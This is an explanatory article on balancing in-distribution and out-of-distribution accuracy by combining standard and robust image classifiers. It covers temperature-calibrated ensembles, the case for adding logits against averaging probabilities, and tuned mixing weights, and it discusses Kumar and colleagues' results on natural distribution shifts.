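# Combining standard and robust image classifiers to balance accuracy on familiar and shifted data

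## Standard and robust classifiers, and why neither is enough

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Today it is nearly always a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Ordinary training sets the parameters by minimising the average loss on labelled examples, where the loss is high if the network gives the right label a low probability. New pictures are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a shifted distribution with the same classes, such as sketches instead of photos or satellite images of another region. Classifiers are usually less accurate on OOD pictures.

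A standard model is a classifier trained in the ordinary way, with all its parameters fitted to ID data. A robust model is trained with some procedure meant to raise OOD accuracy, which often lowers ID accuracy. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, can serve as either. Its image encoder and text encoder turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and training on captioned web images makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a lemon") and picks the class whose caption matches best. This is the zero-shot model, which needs no training on the task and serves as the robust model. Fine-tuning CLIP, which means training all its parameters further on labelled images from the task, produces the standard model.

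Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, using ViT-B/16, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The fine-tuned model classified 81.7% of new ImageNet photos correctly and the zero-shot model 68.4%. On ImageNet-R, which holds paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes, the fine-tuned model scored 52.4% and the zero-shot model 77.5%. The zero-shot model probably scored higher on art than on photos because ImageNet-R has fewer classes, so the useful comparison is between the two models on the same test. If we take these figures at face value, the fine-tuned model would classify more pictures correctly overall until renditions made up about a third of the total. A user who tracks only overall accuracy could therefore miss the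 fine-tuned model's weakness on renditions for a long time.

The drop in OOD accuracy depends on who did the fine-tuning. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the same version of CLIP, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R fell only half as much.

| Test set | Fine-tuned, Kumar and colleagues | Zero-shot, Kumar and colleagues | Fine-tuned, Wortsman and colleagues | Zero-shot, Wortsman and colleagues |
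|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 81.7% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 68.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a re-collected test set) | 71.5% | 61.9% | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 52.4% | 77.5% | 65.6% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 40.5% | 48.2% | 46.3% | 48.2% |

The two fine-tuned models are 0.4 points apart on ImageNet and 13 points apart on ImageNet-R. Training settings are a likely reason. Wortsman and colleagues found that models trained with two different learning rates could differ by 0.3 points in accuracy on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data.

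ImageNet-V2 closely imitates the original test set. In that row, the standard model beats the robust one by about ten points, so whether a model counts as robust depends on the shift.

The trade-off persists. *TRACER* (2026) describes fine-tuning on ImageNet and testing on its shifted versions as standard practice, and calls the tension between ID and OOD accuracy the central difficulty. The loss in OOD accuracy can be small, though. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning a coarser-grained CLIP model, ViT-B/32, raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 74.9% and lowered average OOD accuracy from 57.4% to 56.6%.

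### Why ordinary training goes wrong under shift

A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose a classifier is trained on pictures of black bears and sloth bears, all labelled "bear", and is later tested on brown bears and polar bears. A sloth bear's shaggy mane is an excellent cue in the training pictures but is missing from the test pictures. The average training loss does not penalise relying on the mane.

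Worse, networks tend to prefer such cues when they are simple. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a network favours the rule with the lowest total of two terms. The rule's complexity counts once, and a penalty is added for every label it predicts badly. With little data, a crude shortcut has the lowest total. A more complex feature takes over only when there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh its extra complexity. On this account, more data does not always help, because past some point the network can also learn complex cues that are themselves unreliable. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves the preference for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, in one simple setting where the true signal is XOR (whether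 two inputs differ) and a shortcut is also available.

The preference for simple features depends partly on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages that put a handwritten digit beside a photo of an object, so that either half was enough to determine the label. Networks with the usual activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) relied mostly on the digits. Other activation functions could make networks rely more on either half, although with enough training the networks gradually went back to using the simple features.

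Fine-tuning a pretrained model like CLIP adds a second problem, which can occur even without a spurious feature. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this problem for linear networks, and a simple example illustrates it. Suppose the input is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true answer is $x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained feature is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so it equals the true answer. A last layer multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at 0. In all the training data, $x_2 = 0$.

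- If training adjusts only $v$, it reaches $v = 1$, and the network is right everywhere.
- If training adjusts everything, $v$ and $b_1$ grow together until $vb_1 = 1$, which happens at about $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$. But $b_2$ never moves, because no training example involves $x_2$. The network is perfect on ID data and answers 0.79 where it should answer 1 on an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

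The pretrained feature was correct, but fine-tuning distorted it, changing it only in the directions the training data covered. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports the same kind of distortion in CLIP itself.

### Five ways to make a robust model

The first remedy, used in the example above, is to train only the last layer and freeze the rest. Across ten distribution shifts, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy ID and 59% OOD, against 83% and 66% for last-layer training. Last-layer training has this OOD advantage only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. On CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, full fine-tuning was more accurate both ID and OOD. Training the last layer first and then the whole network did better than either method alone, so some of the trade-off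 can be removed without combining two models.

Zero-shot prompting uses a pretrained model without training it on the task. It is robust because the pretraining data is broad, but its weakness is that it never adapts to the task's labels and images.

A third approach removes unreliable inputs. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) classified satellite images as cropland or not, training on Iowa, Missouri and Illinois and testing on Indiana and Kentucky. Adding location coordinates and vegetation measurements to the input raised ID accuracy from 94.5% to 95.3% but lowered OOD accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%. The coordinates caused the drop, because they help a model interpolate between known places but mislead it in new ones. During pretraining, the robust model learns to predict the extra information instead of taking it as input, which forces it to find features that carry over to new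 places. It reached 91.6% OOD accuracy. The trade-off was clearer on a second task, classifying land cover with Africa held out. The model with climate data as an input scored 76.6% ID and 54.8% OOD, while the robust model scored 72.5% and 61.0%.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a classifier to minimise the loss of the worst group rather than the average loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups set in advance, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Without strong regularisation the method fails, because a large network can fit every training example in every group, which leaves no group with a high training loss to reduce. With strong regularisation (penalties or early stopping that prevent a perfect fit), accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to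 40 points on three tasks. In this original form, group DRO requires somebody to know the groups and label them.

CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty when the statistics of a network's internal features differ between domains, such as wildlife cameras at different sites, in the hope that features that look alike across known sites will carry over to unknown ones. In the version for deep networks, *Deep CORAL* (2016), one of the domains was the unlabelled target data. In their work on ensembles, Kumar and colleagues use a CORAL model for wildlife photos that gained about two points at new camera sites and lost about half a point at the old ones.

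These remedies do not always reduce ID accuracy. On a face dataset in the same work, the robust model was four points more accurate than the standard one even on ID data. But where the trade-off does exist, using only one of the two models means losing accuracy on either ID or shifted data.

### The goal, and the data allowed

Write $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{id}}(f)$ for the fraction of ID examples that a model $f$ gets wrong, and $\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{ood}}(f)$ for the same fraction OOD. Kumar and colleagues ask for a combined model $f_{\mathrm{comb}}$ that satisfies two conditions at once:

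$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{id}}(f_{\mathrm{comb}}) \le \mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{id}}(f_{\mathrm{std}}), \qquad \mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{ood}}(f_{\mathrm{comb}}) \le \mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{ood}}(f_{\mathrm{rob}}).$$

With the CLIP models, a combination needs at least 81.7% on ImageNet to match the standard model and 77.5% on ImageNet-R to match the robust one. Choosing between the models at random for each picture would miss both targets, with about 75% and 65%. To reach them, a combination has to favour the model that is right on at least some of the pictures where the two differ. Matching the robust model is a weak requirement on ImageNet-V2, because the standard model already does this on its own.

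The limits on data make this hard. Whoever builds the combination may not use OOD data or extra unlabelled data, because the user often does not know which shift is coming. The ban on unlabelled data rules out self-training, where one model labels new examples for another to learn from. The builder may use ID validation data, meaning labelled examples from the training distribution that neither model trained on. But ID validation accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy, as the two fine-tuned CLIP models in the table show.

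The rule covers only the combining step. The robust model may already have been trained on data from outside the familiar distribution. Xie and colleagues pretrained theirs on unlabelled images that included the OOD regions, and CLIP was trained on web images from far beyond ImageNet. The results therefore show how well one can combine two models once a robust one exists.

### Confidence, calibration and averaging

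A classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for lemon, orange and tennis ball become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier predicts lemon with 67% confidence.

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and gets 80 of them right. Many networks get fewer right. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training pushes its confidence higher because that still lowers the loss.

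Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weights each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and 48 of them (80%) are right, a gap of 10 points. The other 40 have an average confidence of 60% and 22 (55%) are right, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8%.

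The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number $T$, fitted on validation data. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in lemon drops from 67% to 51%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of one large network from 5.5% to 1.9% this way. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also uses temperature scaling when comparing models, because differences in overall confidence can otherwise hide trends between them.

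That common scale matters as soon as two models share a decision. Output averaging runs both models and averages their probabilities, with a mixing weight $w$ for the standard model and $1 - w$ for the robust one. Take a painting of a lemon and equal weights:

| | Lemon | Orange | Tennis ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Standard model | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Average | **50%** | 40% | 10% |
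| Standard model, logits three times as large | 11% | 89% | 0.4% |
| Average with the robust model | 41% | **54%** | 5% |

Tripling the standard model's logits does not change its prediction of orange, but it makes the model overconfident enough that the average also predicts orange. Dividing those logits by $T = 3$ would restore the correct answer.

Parameter averaging combines two networks into one by averaging each parameter, so a parameter that is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. The new network takes half as much compute to run as the pair, but its output is generally not the average of theirs. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $v$ returns the input unchanged both when $b = v = 1$ and when $b = v = -1$. Averaging the parameters of these two equivalent networks makes both parameters 0, so the output is always 0. The method therefore needs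 networks whose parameters already correspond, as a model's do before and after fine-tuning.

A standard and a robust model can be combined in four ways. An ID-calibrated ensemble calibrates both models on ID validation data and averages their outputs with equal weight, while a tuned ensemble uses the mixing weight that gives the highest ID validation accuracy. Parameter averaging merges the two networks into one. The fourth method gives each image its own mixing weight.

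## Calibrating both models and averaging them equally

The ID-calibrated ensemble of Kumar and colleagues takes two finished classifiers and fits one number for each, in four steps:

1. Measure the standard model's accuracy on the ID validation data.
2. Find the temperature $T_{\mathrm{std}}$ at which the model's average confidence on that data equals its accuracy.
3. Repeat both steps for the robust model to get $T_{\mathrm{rob}}$.
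4. For each new input, divide each model's logits by its temperature, turn them into probabilities with softmax, and average the two sets of probabilities. The class with the highest average is the prediction.

If $f_{\mathrm{std}}(x)$ and $f_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)$ are the two models' logits for an input $x$, the ensemble's probability for class $y$ is

$$p_{\mathrm{ens}}(y \mid x) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_{\mathrm{std}}(x)}{T_{\mathrm{std}}}\right)_{\!y} + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)}{T_{\mathrm{rob}}}\right)_{\!y}.$$

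Average confidence falls as the temperature rises, so a binary search can find each model's temperature. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the validation examples, and its average confidence is 90% at $T = 1$ and 70% at $T = 2$. Its average confidence matches its accuracy somewhere between those temperatures, so the search tries 1.5. If the average confidence there is 78%, the search tries 1.25 next, and it keeps halving the interval in this way.

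Kumar and colleagues calibrated the models with 500 labelled examples. This was enough even on ImageNet, where it amounts to one example for every two classes. On new photos, the fine-tuned CLIP model had an average confidence of 82.1% and an accuracy of 81.7%, and the zero-shot model had an average confidence of 68.1% and an accuracy of 68.4%.

An example with two classes, A and B, shows how the temperatures can change a prediction. The standard model's logits are (4, 0) and the robust model's are (0, 1.5). Suppose the search finds a temperature of 4 for the standard model and 1 for the robust model.

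| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, raw | 98% | 2% |
| Robust model, raw | 18% | 82% |
| Average of the raw probabilities | **58%** | 42% |
| Standard model, logits divided by 4 | 73% | 27% |
| Average after calibration | 46% | **54%** |

When two models disagree on a two-class task, their equal average always predicts the class chosen by the more confident model. Before calibration, the standard model was more confident, at 98% against the robust model's 82%. After calibration, the robust model is more confident, at 82% against 73%. Even with equal weights, a model therefore has more influence on the inputs where it is more confident.

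*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that dividing logits by a temperature before averaging can change the predicted class, but rescaling the average afterwards cannot. Calibrating only after averaging therefore gives better confidence estimates but the same predictions as a plain ensemble.

### A weaker condition than calibration

Temperature scaling usually picks the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood. The method of matching average confidence to accuracy comes from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift*. They wanted to let hospitals help calibrate a shared classifier without revealing patient records. With this method, each hospital has to report only the classifier's accuracy and average confidence.

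The matching condition is strictly weaker than calibration. Suppose a model makes half its predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes the other half at 60% confidence and gets 70% right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the search would not adjust it, even though its ECE is 10%.

In practice, the matching shortcut seems to calibrate about as well as ordinary temperature scaling. On the unaltered CIFAR-100 test images, Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 3.2% with matching and 4.6% with ordinary temperature scaling. On ImageNet both methods gave 2.4%, and on CIFAR-10 matching was slightly worse, at 0.9% against 0.8%. They fitted each temperature on data from the same distribution as the test data, so these figures support the method only for ID data.

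### Why adding logits can be the best combination

Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, no other way of combining the two outputs is more accurate on ID data. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns a close relative of the method, in which the two models' logits are added. It has three conditions:

- The two outputs are independent given the label. Among pictures of bears, for instance, knowing the standard model's output gives no information about the robust model's output.
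- Both models are calibrated on ID data.
- All classes are equally common.

Write $s$ for the standard model's logits on some input and $r$ for the robust model's. The best prediction is the label with the highest probability given both. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to how common the label is, times how likely the two outputs are for that label:

$$P(y \mid s, r) \;\propto\; P(y)\,P(s, r \mid y).$$

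Because the outputs are independent given the label, $P(s, r \mid y)$ equals $P(s \mid y)\,P(r \mid y)$. Bayes' rule for each model separately then turns $P(r \mid y)$ into $P(y \mid r)\,P(r)/P(y)$, and does the same for $s$. The terms $P(r)$ and $P(s)$ do not depend on the label, so they cannot affect which label wins. What remains is

$$P(y \mid s, r) \;\propto\; \frac{P(y \mid s)\,P(y \mid r)}{P(y)}.$$

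Calibration now links these probabilities to the logits. It means that $P(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(r)_y$, which is proportional to $e^{r_y}$, and likewise for $s$. Therefore

$$P(y \mid s, r) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(r_y + s_y - \log P(y)\bigr).$$

When the classes are equally common, $\log P(y)$ is the same for every label, so the most probable label is the one with the largest sum $r_y + s_y$. Always choosing the most probable label gives the lowest possible error, which completes the proof.

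By this result, no rule that uses only the two models' outputs can improve on the equal average, whether it uses one model alone, a different fixed weight, or a weight that varies with the models' confidence. A rule that also uses the image could still do better.

Adding logits is the same as multiplying the models' probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to 1. If both models give class A 80% in a two-class task, the products are 0.64 for A and 0.04 for B, so the combined probability of A is 94%, whereas averaging the probabilities would leave it at 80%. Two independent pieces of evidence for A justify more confidence than either does alone.

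When some classes are more common than others, the combination needs the correction term $-\log P(y)$, which can change the predicted class. Suppose 90% of pictures belong to class A and the rest to class B, and both models give A a probability of 70%. Both outputs are evidence against A, because 70% is well below A's frequency of 90%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each class and dividing by the class's frequency gives 0.49/0.9 = 0.54 for A and 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for B. The best prediction is therefore B, with a probability of 62%, even though both models predict A.

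The formula that Kumar and colleagues test has no such correction, although species in wildlife photos, for example, are unlikely to be equally common. The theorem also requires stronger calibration than a single temperature can guarantee. Among all inputs to which a model gives probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the three labels must occur with those frequencies. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the method to work, but it does not guarantee the ensemble's accuracy in the experiments.

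### How independent are the two models?

Independence is the least plausible of the conditions. Kumar and colleagues motivate it by pointing out that ordinary training favours simple spurious features. If the standard model relies on those features and the robust model on others, the two might supply separate evidence about the label. But both models are likely to misclassify pictures that are blurry, cluttered or wrongly labelled.

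Many of the pairs also come from the same pretrained network, as the two CLIP models do. On four other datasets, the robust model is a pretrained network with a new last layer, and the standard model is the same network after full fine-tuning.

Researchers can measure directly how much two models' errors overlap. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) checks whether its classifiers make complementary errors by counting how often two models disagree and how often both are wrong, among other measures. If two models misclassify 20% and 30% of the pictures in a class and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 6% of the pictures. If both were wrong on 15%, that would show strong dependence. Kumar and colleagues don't report these counts for their pairs of models.

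How much a violation matters depends on its form. If the two models were identical, adding their logits would double every logit, which would make the ensemble overconfident but leave its predictions unchanged. If the robust model's output were instead the standard model's output plus noise, the best combination would ignore the robust model, and weighting the two equally would lower accuracy.

The real pairs do not seem to be like this, since the ensemble was more accurate than the standard model on ID data in eight of nine datasets. The robust models must therefore have contributed useful information, even if it was not independent.

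### Results on 11 natural shifts

Kumar and colleagues took most of their models from earlier studies, which makes it less likely that they chose pairs to suit the method. They sort the natural shifts into three kinds:

- **New places.** Cropland and Landcover train on some regions and test on others, and iWildCam tests on photos from new wildlife cameras.
- **New subtypes.** Living-17 and Entity-30 keep broad classes such as "bear" but change the kinds of bear.
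- **New styles.** DomainNet trains on sketches and tests on photos. CelebA trains on faces without hats and tests on faces with hats. Another test trains on the small photos of CIFAR-10 and tests on those of a similar collection, STL-10. The last three tests are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

Landcover is not an image dataset. Its inputs are time series of satellite measurements, so only ten of the eleven shifts concern pictures.

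| Average accuracy over natural shifts | Standard | Robust | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 88.7% | 86.8% | **90.3%** |
| OOD | 65.2% | 72.3% | **74.5%** |

On average, then, the ensemble beats the standard model on ID data and the robust model on OOD data. But the averages include tests without a real trade-off. On DomainNet, CelebA and Living-17 the robust model is at least as accurate as the standard one even on ID data, and on ImageNet-V2 the standard model is the better of the two under shift. On the other seven tests each model wins on one side, and the ensemble has to match the winner on both:

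| Test | Standard, ID | Ensemble, ID | Robust, OOD | Ensemble, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 97.4% | 97.2% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Landcover | 76.9% | 77.2% | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| Cropland | 95.3% | 95.6% | 89.8% | 91.3% |
| iWildCam | 82.4% | 84.0% | 63.0% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R | 81.7% | 82.0% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7% | 82.0% | 48.2% | 52.3% |

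It succeeds on six of the seven and misses the seventh by 0.2 points on ID data. Some margins are too small to mean much. For instance, the ensemble leads by 0.4 points on Landcover's OOD accuracy, but the uncertainty in that accuracy is about one point. The largest OOD gains, on ImageNet-Sketch and iWildCam, each come from a single pair of models, so we don't know how much they would vary with a new training run.

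The three ImageNet tests all use the same pair of CLIP models, so the 11 shifts involve only nine pairs. Averaging the three ImageNet OOD results and counting them as one lowers the ensemble's lead over the robust model from 2.2 points to about 1.5. ImageNet-V2 alone accounts for nearly half of the original lead, because the zero-shot model does poorly there.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the ensemble on three datasets in which a spurious feature points to the wrong label after the shift. On these, its OOD accuracy was between those of the two models. Across all 14 tests, the ensemble's average OOD accuracy was practically the same as the robust model's (74.7% vs. 74.6%), and its average ID accuracy was higher (90.0% vs. 86.9%).

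### What calibration adds to a plain average

A plain ensemble averages the raw probabilities without temperature scaling. Over the same 14 tests it reached 73.1% OOD, so calibration added 1.6 points. On ID data the difference was smaller, 90.0% against 89.4%. The OOD gain varied widely across datasets in Kumar and colleagues' results. The table gives OOD accuracy for each dataset and includes versions that add logits for comparison.

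| Test | Plain, probabilities | Calibrated, probabilities | Plain, logits | Calibrated, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 64.6% | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.0% |
| DomainNet | 78.7% | **86.1%** | 75.7% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Living-17 | 81.8% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Landcover | 59.5% | 60.8% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| Cropland | 90.9% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
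| CelebA | 76.9% | 77.6% | 76.9% | 77.6% |
| iWildCam | 65.3% | 66.3% | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.5% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 73.4% | 73.2% | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 52.0% | 52.3% | 52.1% | 52.3% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.4% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Waterbirds | 66.9% | **81.1%** | 66.9% | 81.1% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 76.0% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

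Calibration raised accuracy by 7.4 points on DomainNet and 14.2 on Waterbirds, which is 21.6 of the net 22.7 points gained across all 14 tests. The other twelve tests improved by less than 0.1 points on average, partly because calibration lowered accuracy on CivilComments by 4.2 points. On Waterbirds, the calibrated ensemble still scored 7 points below the robust model alone.

On the 11 natural shifts, calibration raised the ensemble's average OOD accuracy from 73.4% to 74.5%, and more than half of that gain came from DomainNet. The plain ensemble's 73.4% was already higher than the robust model's 72.3%, and its ID average of 89.9% was higher than the standard model's 88.7%. Most of the benefit on natural shifts therefore comes from simply combining two different models. An earlier version of the work, *Calibrated Ensembles*, found much the same on six datasets. Plain averaging matched the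 standard model on ID data and was only slightly less accurate than the robust model on OOD data, and calibration removed that difference.

Calibration is still worth doing, because it takes almost no extra work and protects against large failures like the one on DomainNet. It seems to help more when the models start out badly calibrated. On Entity-30 and CIFAR-10, both models had an ECE of about 1% on ID data before calibration, and calibrating them added 0.1 points to OOD accuracy. On Landcover, DomainNet and iWildCam, where the standard model's ECE was between 6.7% and 10.9%, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 7.4 points. A builder can measure ECE on validation data before deciding whether to calibrate.

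This also helps explain why earlier work found no benefit from the step. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, averaged networks with the same design and training recipe but different random starting points. Calibrating the members changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 0.04 points. Such networks tend to be similarly overconfident, so none of them dominates the average. A standard and a robust model are trained differently, and one can easily be much more overconfident than the other.

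Wu and Gales also found that an average of calibrated models is underconfident. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the mean of its members' confidences, and it is lower whenever they predict different classes. For the CLIP pair on ImageNet, that mean is about 75%, but the ensemble is right 82% of the time, so its confidence is at least 7 points too low on average. A user who needs reliable confidence figures can fit another temperature to the average, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

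### Ensembles of two standard or two robust models

Averaging two networks often raises accuracy even when they are of the same kind. To separate this general benefit from the benefit of mixing standard and robust models, Kumar and colleagues also averaged two standard models together and two robust models together, calibrating all of them. They did this on six datasets for which they had several models of each kind.

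| Average over six datasets | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | **91.8%** | **76.5%** |

The mixed pair has the best averages, but its OOD lead over a pair of robust models is only 0.3 points. The robust pair is more accurate OOD on DomainNet, Living-17 and CelebA, while the mixed pair is more accurate on the other three datasets. On ID data, a pair of standard models beats the mixed pair on Entity-30, CIFAR-10 and Landcover, the only three of these datasets where the standard model is clearly more accurate ID than the robust one.

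A user who cared only about ID accuracy, or only about OOD accuracy, would often do as well with two standard models or two robust models as with one of each. The mixed pair is useful because it comes close to the better of those pairs on both measures. On Entity-30, for example, the mixed pair scored 93.7% ID and 64.7% OOD, while two standard models scored 94.0% and 61.7%, and two robust models scored 90.9% and 63.8%.

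### Averaging probabilities or adding logits

The theorem adds logits, but the recommended method averages probabilities. With two classes, both give the same predictions. If the models give class A probabilities $p$ and $q$, the average favours A when $p + q > 1$. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which favours A when $pq > (1-p)(1-q)$, and this simplifies to the same condition. The two versions therefore have identical scores on Cropland, CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments.

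With more classes the two rules can disagree, mainly when one model gives a class almost no probability. Suppose that, for one painting, the robust model gives 90% to lemon, 5% to orange and 5% to tennis ball, while the standard model gives them 0.1%, 60% and 39.9%. Averaging ranks lemon highest, with 45%. Multiplying ranks orange highest, because the standard model's 0.1% makes the product for lemon very small.

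Adding calibrated logits gives a model's near-zero probabilities a lot of influence. This is justified on ID data but may not be under a shift, when a model can be nearly certain for reasons that no longer hold. That probably explains why averaging calibrated probabilities gave 77.9% on ImageNet-R, while adding calibrated logits gave 73.7%. For this pair of models, only averaging probabilities reached the OOD target of matching the zero-shot model's 77.5%.

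Averaging calibrated probabilities scored 74.7% OOD over all 14 tests, while adding calibrated logits scored 74.4%. ImageNet-R and DomainNet account for the whole difference, and the choice of method matters much less elsewhere. Adding logits scored higher on five of the other eight tests with more than two classes. The two methods' ID scores never differed by more than 0.3 points.

A more recent study supports averaging logits. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) tested ensembles on CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors expressing emotions, with some networks receiving only the sound and others only the video. Averaging raw logits, which gives the same predictions as adding them, was the most accurate method for every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging calibrated probabilities came second and averaging raw probabilities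 came last.

The two findings are compatible. Sound and video are separate sources of evidence, so their errors should be closer to independent than those of two networks given the same picture. The accuracies fit this explanation. One sound network and one video network together scored 71.1%, against 62.8% for two video networks and 58.2% for two sound networks. This gain from mixing is far larger than the one Kumar and colleagues saw on ID data. Burenko and Vetrov also tested on data like their training data, so their experiment is closer to the conditions of Proposition 4.1, where adding logits is the best rule. For a standard and a robust image classifier facing an unknown shift, averaging probabilities looks safer, though the evidence comes mostly from one test.

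Burenko and Vetrov also show a case where an equal combination can fail. They trained one network on 5% of the CIFAR-100 training images and another on 95%, and gave each a different picture of the same object class at test time. Averaging the two networks' raw logits gave 74.1% accuracy, while two networks of the stronger kind reached 78.5%. Calibration might have helped by reducing the weaker network's influence.

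When an ensemble adds its models' logits, calibration amounts to choosing a mixing weight. With temperatures of 4 and 1, as in the first example, the sum is $s/4 + r$. This gives the same predictions as a weighted average of the raw logits with 20% of the weight on the standard model and 80% on the robust one. The calibrated ensemble derives that weight from the two models' confidence, whereas a tuned ensemble uses the weight with the highest validation accuracy.

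## Choosing the mixing weight by validation accuracy

A tuned ensemble uses the validation data more directly than calibration does, by setting the mixing weight to the value with the highest ID validation accuracy. Kumar and colleagues tried eleven weights, from 0 (the robust model alone) to 1 (the standard model alone) in steps of 0.1, on the same examples they used for calibration. They tested one version that averages probabilities and another that averages logits.

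Tuning the weight is a simple form of stacking, which Wolpert introduced in *Stacked Generalization* (1992). Stacking trains several models on part of the data and records their predictions on the rest. A second model then learns to combine those predictions, using the correct answers as targets. Wolpert presented this as an improvement on the usual practice of comparing models on held-out data and keeping only the best, and recommended it for almost any real-world prediction problem. In a tuned ensemble, the second model has only one adjustable number, the mixing weight $w$. It combines the first models' probabilities or logits, which fits the finding in *Issues in Stacked Generalization* that stacking works best when the second model receives the first models' confidence as well as their predictions.

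*Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking* (Sill, Takacs and colleagues, 2009) lists successes for stacking in chemistry, spam filtering and the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict customers' film ratings. The winning team earned $1 million with a blend of hundreds of models. The runner-up's blend had the same test error but lost because the team submitted it 20 minutes later.

There are good reasons to expect tuning to beat calibration. Tuning measures the accuracy of the combination itself, whereas calibration treats each model separately and doesn't measure how accurate their average is. Tuning also doesn't require the two models to be independent. If the robust model only repeated the standard model's output with added noise, the search would tend to select a weight near $w = 1$. Because the candidate weights include 0 and 1, the chosen ensemble is always at least as accurate on the validation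 data as the better of the two models.

The case for choosing the weight by validation accuracy applies only to data like the validation data. Wolpert noted that stacking assumes held-out accuracy is a good indicator of accuracy on new cases. In the Netflix contest, the test ratings were among each customer's most recent and so differed from most of the training data. Contestants therefore fitted their blends on a "probe set" drawn at random from the same pool as the test ratings. Sill and colleagues give the general rule that a blend should be optimised for the test distribution. Stacking's best-known success thus depended on labelled data from the shifted distribution, which someone preparing for an unknown shift doesn't have.

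### Temperatures as mixing weights

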